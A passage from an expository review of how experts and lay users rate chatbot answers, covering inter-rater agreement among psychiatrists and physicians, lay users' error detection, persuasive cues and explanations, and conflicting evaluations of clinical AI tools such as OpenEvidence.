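Agreement was much lower in a study of mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together and practising on sample answers. They then separately scored eight qualities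 from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which answer.

The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
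| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

On correctness, only about a fifth of the variation in individual scores reflected differences between the answers.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where safety mattered most. Scores deviated from one another by 0.60 points on the scale for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The deviation was also 0.60 for answers about hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real, since its confidence interval excludes zero, but it is only about 0.14 points.

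After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that would not. Psychiatrist B cared more about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one would make people close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and was the strictest overall, averaging 3.64 against A's 4.19. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three applied different but defensible clinical outlooks, so their disagreement was not simply measurement error.

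The scores for boundaries illustrate this best. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, meaning that the psychiatrists' scores for the same answer differed more than scores drawn at random from the whole set would. A large, steady gap between two raters is enough to produce such a figure, so it need not mean that C disliked the answers that A liked.

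The evidence about harm fits the conclusion less well. Of the three psychiatrists, C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, averaging more than 4.7. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger in the answers, but in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm for severity and no chance of harm for likelihood. Unless C misread the scale, C considered the answers safer than the other two did, while finding them inadequate in other ways.

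Scores bunched near the top of a scale also lower an ICC, because when answers barely differ, small differences between raters make up most of the variation. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experienced assessors of counselling sessions scored within one point of each other 94% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.24 because the sessions varied so little. The low ICCs for harm may partly reflect the same problem, so they are weak evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed about which answers were dangerous.

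### Experts' explanations of their own scores

The interviews took place after the scoring, so the standards the psychiatrists described may only partly have guided their scores. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) looks at this problem in another field. Nine experts in information technology and language processing scored business proposals on six qualities, from technical validity to innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for particular scores. The researchers then adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores.

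When Lin and colleagues added an expert's stated criteria to the background information given to the model, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the experts' reasoning gave the same tally. Lin and colleagues suggest that part of expert judgment is hard to put into words, and that some of the stated criteria were later rationalisations. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, may also have been too weak to use the extra text. Every method they tried predicted fewer than half of each expert's scores exactly.

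Accuracy also depended on the quality being judged. It averaged between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only between 4% and 10% for competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think that a proposal's text contains most of what an expert needs to judge the first three, while the last three require outside knowledge or a value judgment. This is plausible for specificity and innovativeness, but market size seems to require outside knowledge too.

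The experts also re-scored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores they compared, but all their percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight. Even so, the re-scoring measures occasion noise directly, which neither the HealthBench data nor the psychiatry study can do.

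### How much of the disagreement is irreducible

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have made their psychiatrists agree. They argue that there may be no correct answer for discussion to uncover. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that a psychiatrist could concede only by abandoning a clinical philosophy, and that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgment.

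These arguments are stronger for some of the eight qualities than for others. No test can establish how warm a reply should be, but whether it misstates a drug's side effects is a question of fact. The study's correctness scale also required raters to judge the consequences of errors. A score of 1 was for errors that directly risked harm, and a 3 was for limited errors with little effect on decisions. Two psychiatrists could therefore find the same false statement and still give different scores.

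Three raters are also too few to support a general claim about psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues chose them for their different specialties and orientations, which makes disagreement more likely. With only one rater for each outlook, nobody can tell whether a rating reflects the outlook or that person's habits. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement can exist and call for other panels to repeat it.

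More raters would make the average score steadier. If a single rater's ICC is r, the average of k similar raters has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For correctness, the average of three psychiatrists' scores would have an ICC of 3 × 0.204 / (1 + 2 × 0.204), or 0.43. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent by the same convention, would take about 12 psychiatrists. Any two of them would still disagree as much as before, and this calculation doesn't settle whether developers should average such scores.

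The same experts can agree much less when the question changes. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers as correct or incorrect. They could consult a reference answer but did not confer, and their average kappa was 0.61. When they rated how difficult the questions were, alpha was only 0.21. Their training was the same for both tasks, so the lower figure probably reflects the vagueness of "difficult".

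Agreement can be higher in mental health too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters applied specific rules to 94 items, and kappa ranged from 0.50 for the rule on referring users to professional help to 0.88 for the rule on the limits of medication advice. The 0.88 is uncertain because only five items tested that rule. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement. Kappas and ICCs are not directly comparable, and the psychiatry study used different replies. Still, these results make it unlikely that the psychiatrists agreed so little only because the subject was mental health.

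Experts can disagree when the grading rules have a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official grading regulation and a model answer. Alpha was 0.75 on ten of the essays but −0.34 on the other five, which all answered the same question. Some of these candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how to grade that. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8.

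One more sentence in the regulation would probably have removed most of that gap. The researchers did not try this, and they deliberately held no training session because they wanted to observe how the examiners differed. They traced the disagreement to the missing rule only after seeing the scores, and from five essays. But the explanation is specific enough to test by adding the rule and having new examiners grade the same essays.

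The same approach would suit the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. The rubric used one scale to rate both whether a reply makes the chatbot's role clear and whether it recommends professional care when needed. Splitting the scale into two yes-or-no questions would let A and C record the same facts about most replies. They might still disagree about whether a chatbot should have to remind users that it is an AI. Psychiatrists can offer evidence, for instance on whether reminders put off people in distress, but the developer has to choose a policy and write it into the criterion.

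## What users without domain knowledge catch and miss

When experts disagree about an answer, they often agree on the facts but differ over what a good answer requires. Lay users often can't tell whether an answer is true, but they still catch some errors. It therefore helps to treat them as imperfect detectors with a sensitivity (the share of wrong answers they flag) and a specificity (the share of correct answers they accept).

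Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 80% of them are correct. A user flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Approved | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The user approves 800 answers, of which 720 (90%) are correct, and flags 200, of which 120 (60%) are wrong. The user's approval therefore raises the chance that an answer is correct from 80% to 90%. But the user also approves 80 wrong answers, and a developer who treated every flag as an error would penalise the model for 80 correct answers.

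A user's approval is evidence that an answer is correct only if the user flags wrong answers more often than correct ones. The readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues barely did so. Even if every low-accuracy answer had been wrong and every high-accuracy one correct, their approval would have raised the probability that an answer was correct from 80% to only about 81%.

### The gap in knowledge

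GPQA, released in 2023 by researchers at New York University and Anthropic, is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. According to the benchmark directory LabIndex, experts answering in their own field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web.

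Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share they know, k, satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = score. By this formula, k is about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, a wider gap than the one between their raw scores.

These figures are now out of date as a comparison with machines. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in September 2026 with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores are so near the maximum. Between 5% and 10% of the questions may be invalid, which leaves little room for improvement. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the experts' 65% as their score on Diamond, but LabIndex lists 81.3%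 for that subset. The models' lead is smaller with the LabIndex figure, but still clear.

A lay user's flag is weaker evidence of an error when the model is more accurate. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time and the user flagged wrong and correct answers at the same rates as before, the user would flag 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 24% of the flagged answers would then be wrong, down from 60%. The user might also catch a smaller share of the errors, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

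GPQA tests whether people can find an answer, so it doesn't directly measure how well they judge one they are given. Chatbot users already have an answer and an explanation and only have to assess them. That can be much easier than finding the answer. For example, someone can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in.

### Direct tests of error detection

For *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 laypeople to judge 500 answers to health questions. The researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to about three-quarters of the questions. Three experts and three laypeople judged each answer. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct answers, was 0.70 for the experts and 0.57 for the laypeople.

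The study's accuracy and recall figures also allow an estimate of sensitivity and specificity, assuming the 500 answers had the same proportion of wrong answers as the full dataset.

| Source of the questions | Laypeople: wrong flagged | Laypeople: correct passed | Experts: wrong flagged | Experts: correct passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 59% | 91% | 78% | 90% |
| MedicationQA | 55% | 67% | 73% | 73% |
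| LiveQA | 47% | 61% | 60% | 56% |

On HealthQA, laypeople performed almost the same as the user in the example. Medical experts wrote those questions, which are short and general, such as what the symptoms of tonsillitis are. LiveQA contains real questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. They average 42 words and often describe a personal situation. On LiveQA, laypeople flagged 47% of the wrong answers and 39% of the correct ones, so their verdicts barely separated the two. The experts did only slightly better, which suggests that a medical degree helps less when the question is complicated or unclear.

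Some of the experts' advantage may come from looking things up. They said they relied on prior knowledge and on public reference sites, including WebMD and the website of Britain's National Health Service. The errors in the study may also differ from those a chatbot makes by accident, because GPT-3.5 produced them on request. The researchers report a kappa of 0.83 for agreement between the experts' verdicts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with expert accuracy of between 59% and 81%.

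Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied errors that arose naturally. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT and compared its replies with the human answers marked as accepted. They found incorrect information in 52% of the ChatGPT answers and judged 77% wordier than the human ones. In a separate test, twelve programmers generally rated the human answers higher, but they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked misinformation in its answers 39% of the time.

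These participants could program, so they were not lay users, but programming covers so many languages and tools that someone can be an adjacent expert on most questions about it. The study shows that people with general competence in a field miss many errors, although the exact share is uncertain with only 12 participants. The ChatGPT version they judged is also long out of date.

The third test concerns a quality harder to check than a fact. In *What Users Cannot See*, 94 US adults each read a post by someone in distress and three replies from GPT-5.6: one without special instructions, one acting as a close friend and one acting as a therapist. The participants looked for several behaviours, including endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. About three people rated each reply, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

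A majority of the lay raters detected endorsement in 18 of the 30 instances where two clinically trained raters had both found it (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). Specificity was 86%. The lay raters detected a larger share of the soothing instances (86%) but also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none.

Lay raters' failure to notice endorsement matters because the model's instructions affected how often it confirmed people's existing view of a conflict. Across about 9,000 replies, the friend instructions increased endorsement and the therapist instructions reduced it. The raters found the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who relied on those scores would not notice the difference in endorsement.

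But endorsement is not an error in itself, since a person who complains of unfair treatment may be right. The experts' scores were also an uncertain standard, because the average lay score agreed with the average expert score about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. The result for the 30 clear instances is more reliable, because both experts marked all of them.

In all three studies, people caught about 60% of the problems at best, but this similarity is a coincidence. Each study chose its own material, and easier errors would have produced a higher figure. Detection was much better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), where 38 students who had taken or were taking a relevant physics course judged four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92%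 of the time and accepted the correct ones 79% of the time.

If the students judged the 1,000 answers in the example, about 98% of the answers they approved would be correct, but only 52% of those they flagged would be wrong. The students were suspicious as well as knowledgeable, and suspicion alone raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Students who used AI more frequently did worse, but four solutions are too few to say much about why.

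### Cues that stand in for knowledge

People who can't check a claim have to judge it by something else, such as how the text looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's explanation helps people judge its answer. Participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Few of them had specialist knowledge of the topics. The questions ranged from trivia to professional exams, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

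The researchers summarised the results with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants' confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models, while the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

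Longer explanations made people trust answers more but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A second experiment compared long explanations from GPT-3.5 (median 115 words), short ones (median 34 words), and answers with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least, but AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging the answers than the others.

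Explanations can be equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers from an invented chatbot. When an answer came with an explanation but no sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was correct and 5.51 if it was wrong. Similarly, some of the programmers preferred incorrect ChatGPT answers because they were comprehensive and well written.

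People like confident answers even when they know the confidence is unfounded. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) gave paid online workers pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model had no information about. The instructions explained that one reply would state this lack of information and the other would give false information. Participants preferred the false reply 70% of the time. They also preferred unmarked text to a version that marked true and false statements, by 60% to 40%.

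Some people may simply have disliked how the marked version looked, with false statements crossed out in grey, and nobody had a practical need for the information. In written feedback, participants said that admitting ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT, and they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Their choices conflicted with these stated values. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on such choices may be one reason models give overconfident explanations.

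### Which interventions help

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations and source links help people judge an answer. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions after seeing Theta's reply, which was wrong half the time. Replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who disagreed with a wrong reply gave the right answer.

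| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although people still accepted most of the wrong answers. Rejection rates were low partly because the researchers had selected questions that fewer than half of an earlier group answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

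The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was right half the time, and people gave the most correct answers when they had sources alone. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be correct about 65% of the time with sources alone and 69% with both. Accepting every answer would do better, at 80%, because on questions like these people lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

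Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened links. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources far more often, possibly because being watched made them more diligent than usual.

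Contradictions are among the few errors users can catch without knowing the subject. In one reply, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Most people missed or ignored the contradictions, so software that highlights them could help.

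A different approach is to have the model express its doubts. Steyvers and colleagues created versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, then selected participants' ratings of the version that matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, participants distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than they had with the ordinary explanations, and their confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy.

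This did not help participants give better answers of their own, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer is still useful for feedback, because a rater can flag it without knowing the correct one. But the method can't expose errors that the model makes with no sign of uncertainty. When Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on two of them.

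Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues repeated their experiments but made people responsible for checking, by adding a true-or-false question after each choice and a 30-second delay for anyone who got it wrong. The preference for unmarked text fell from 60% to 51%, but the preference for confident falsehoods hardly changed, at 68%.

### When the user supplies the facts

In these experiments, people judged answers to questions that the researchers had chosen. A patient also has to describe the problem, and a poor description can produce a poor answer from a good model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the whole exchange in a randomised trial in Nature Medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and assigned each person to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally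 use. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating it at home.

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that people using the chatbots named a correct condition about 34% of the time and chose the right course of action less than half the time. They did no better than the control group, most of whom used Google. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition 94% of the time.

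The two groups of answers were based on different descriptions, so the 60-point difference doesn't measure how badly people judge answers. In about half of the failures, the user seemed to be at fault, often for leaving out important symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not their location or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The models also made errors, and one gave a participant an emergency number with too few digits. Nature Asia (2026) also describes both kinds of problem in its summary of 30 conversations the researchers inspected.

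The gallstones case also shows a limit of expert review, because the verdict can depend on whether the reviewer knows what the user left out. A physician who read only the conversation might accept indigestion as a reasonable suggestion for such a vague complaint, while one who knew the full scenario would call the same answer wrong, or at least insufficient, because the model should have asked for more detail.

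The participants were role-playing, and people with real pain might describe it more fully. OpenAI told reporters that it has since retired the model used in the trial and that ChatGPT is now about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions addresses one of the main causes of failure, but only a new trial with current models could show how much it helps.

### What lay users know better

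The person asking often knows more than any expert about what would make an answer sufficient. A dietitian can check the protein content of a meal plan, but only the client knows whether the plan fits a weekly budget, a shared kitchen or a dislike of fish.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues followed their comparison of expert and LLM judges with *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), which looked at what different people want from an answer. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for answers in their fields. Five language models also wrote criteria, as did ten lay users who had previously seen a dietitian or nutritionist or had help with mathematics. The human participants wrote some criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three answers.

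For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For advice on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, a dietitian specified how to calculate fluid intake from body weight, while a lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease and its effects. Lay users also asked for affordable foods, plain language, clear headings and step-by-step working. The models' criteria mostly restated the request in general terms.

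When reading the answers, experts also tended to add criteria after finding errors, while lay users tended to add them after finding gaps. For example, a lay user might notice that a reply never explains an unfamiliar term, which an expert who knows the term could easily overlook. The division was not absolute, since dietitians also wanted to know about a person's history, preferences and state of mind, and the teachers wanted explanations in manageable steps.

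The study included only 20 people and two fields, so it can't show how often each kind of criterion appears. It also did not test whether answers that met the lay users' criteria helped them more. A clear layout can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people may think they understand an explanation when they don't. Lay users are the best source on whether a meal plan is affordable or a term needs explaining, but when they say they understood an answer, evaluators should check, for example by asking them to put it in their own words or say what they would do next.

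## Whether one group's judgments hold for another

Specialists are expensive and scarce, so developers want to know how far other physicians or ordinary users can stand in for them. That depends on transfer, which is how well one group's judgments predict another's. Transfer can vary with how the judgments are used. For example, lay users might miss many errors that specialists catch but still rank chatbots in the same order.

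### Testing for transfer

To test whether one group's judgments hold for another, researchers have both groups judge the same answers under the same instructions. Otherwise, the verdicts might differ only because the answers or instructions differed. Each group also needs at least two raters per answer, because the test compares agreement between the groups with agreement within each group.

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) developed a test of this kind at Google. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made four million judgments of facial expressions in the same videos. The researchers' measure, cross-kappa, works like Cohen's kappa but compares each rater only with raters from another group.

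Disagreement inside a group limits how well anyone else can agree with it. If two specialists often give the same answer different scores, no generalist can match both. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, which divides the correlation between two sets of scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

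Wong and colleagues use the same formula with cross-kappa in place of r and each group's internal agreement as its reliability. Suppose specialists' and generalists' scores correlate at 0.40, and their reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.64. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.50 × 0.64) = 0.40 / 0.57, or about 0.71.

With ratings this noisy, two groups with identical standards would reach a correlation of only 0.57, so 0.40 is better than it looks. The maximum correlation can be much lower. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, a single psychiatrist's correctness scores had a reliability of 0.204, so their correlation with the scores of an equally inconsistent rater from another group would be only about 0.2, even if both raters had the same standards.

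The uncorrected correlation measures how well one group's scores predict the other's in practice, while the corrected one estimates how similar their underlying standards are. If the developer averaged scores from more raters in both groups, the correlation would rise from 0.40 towards a limit of 0.71. The remaining gap between 0.71 and a perfect correlation of 1 comes from differences in what the groups notice or value, which averaging can't remove.

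A high corrected correlation doesn't show that either group is right, because both may make the same mistake. Correlation also doesn't reflect differences in strictness, so if one group scores every answer one point lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

The test also needs a lot of data. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. The corrected value could be from 0.39 to 0.98, even if the researchers knew both reliabilities exactly. With 1,000 answers, the range for the corrected value narrows to 0.61 to 0.80.

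### Single verdicts and rankings

Developers who want to correct particular answers need one group's judgment of each answer to hold for another group. If they only want to choose the best model, it is enough for the groups to rank the models the same way, which is often easier to achieve because mistakes about individual answers can cancel out.

Suppose chatbot A is right 80% of the time and chatbot B 70% of the time. As in the earlier example, a user flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The user then approves 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of A's answers and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of B's. These approval rates rank the chatbots correctly, even though the user approves 40% of wrong answers. But the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, so the developer needs roughly four times as many answers to measure it equally well.

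This works only if the user is equally good at spotting each chatbot's errors. If B writes more persuasively and the user flags only 30% of its wrong answers, B's approval rate rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%, and the worse chatbot ranks first. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

### General models ahead of clinical tools

Two medical evaluations published in June and July 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Both used practising physicians as judges, and their conclusions may differ because one group judged better than the other.

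The first study began as a preprint with no human judges. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and a competing tool, UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on 1,000 items from HealthBench and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

Nature Medicine later published a revised version, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies. One reviewer called the original evaluation circular because OpenAI had developed the HealthBench benchmark, the model that graded the answers, and the model that scored highest. The reviewer also objected that the public questions might have been in the general models' training data. Another complaint was that the researchers had used the clinical tools through their websites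 but the general models through programming interfaces (APIs), which can change the answers.

The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added a test judged by people. They took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored six systems' answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote each one. Three physicians scored each answer.

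| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The physicians agreed poorly about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, although 89% to 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. When the researchers reduced the scale to acceptable or unacceptable, agreement rose to between 0.55 and 0.83 on a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. These values correspond to raw agreement of about 78% to 92%. The kappa values somewhat overstate agreement beyond chance, because chance agreement is well above 50% when most answers are acceptable.

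The physicians agreed much more closely on which systems were best. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the systems identically, was 0.651. This implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between two physicians' rankings. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Each physician judged about 25 answers per system, enough for much of the noise in individual scores to average out.

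OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The comments that physicians left with low scores only partly support this. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 comments about disorganised answers and only 4 of the 20 about factual errors, but it also received 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, more than any other system. Comments were optional, and the researchers categorised them only afterwards.

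In the second round, the same reviewer said the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed. The reviewer also suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because clinicians experience the format as part of the product. Leaving the answers unmatched is reasonable for choosing a product, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of medical knowledge.

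### OpenEvidence ahead of general models

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence for their benchmark, Real-POCQi (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*). They recruited 149 practising physicians and matched them to questions in their own specialty. Each physician compared two answers side by side, without knowing which systems had written them, and could judge the answers equal.

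The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. When physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations, OpenEvidence led on all five qualities.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
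| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |

Many of these preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points. The lead on accuracy also varied with answer length, from 35.9 points when OpenEvidence's answer was longer to 17.2 when it was shorter.

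When physicians compared the same two answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the four higher values moderate to high, but under a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are only "fair". Even when matched to their specialty, physicians did not agree closely on individual answers.

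### Why the graders alone can't explain the clash

Feng and colleagues used more graders than the Nature Medicine study, from more places and with matched specialties. But the two evaluations differed in almost every other way too.

| | Nature Medicine | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to a hospital's version of GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence, lightly reworded |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
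| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| Rating | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Qualities only this study rated | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Graders | 12 from one institution, no known matching by specialty | 149 from 36 states, matched by specialty |
| Company involvement | None of the tested companies reported as a sponsor | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the graders |

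The questions are one plausible cause of the different results, because each study took its questions from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool won. Clinicians may send different questions to different tools. For example, Adam Rodman, a physician quoted in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but a general model for tricky cases. When Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14.1 points instead of 24.7. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that a kind of tool does better on questions from its own users.

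A change of questions can reorder systems even when the grader stays the same. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one automated grader to test ten systems on Chinese-language medical material. OpenEvidence came seventh on scenarios that stated the clinical question and supplied the relevant facts, but first on scenarios that gave a full laboratory report and left the system to identify the problem. The two sets also had different marking criteria, and the researchers had checked the grader against physicians only on the laboratory scenarios.

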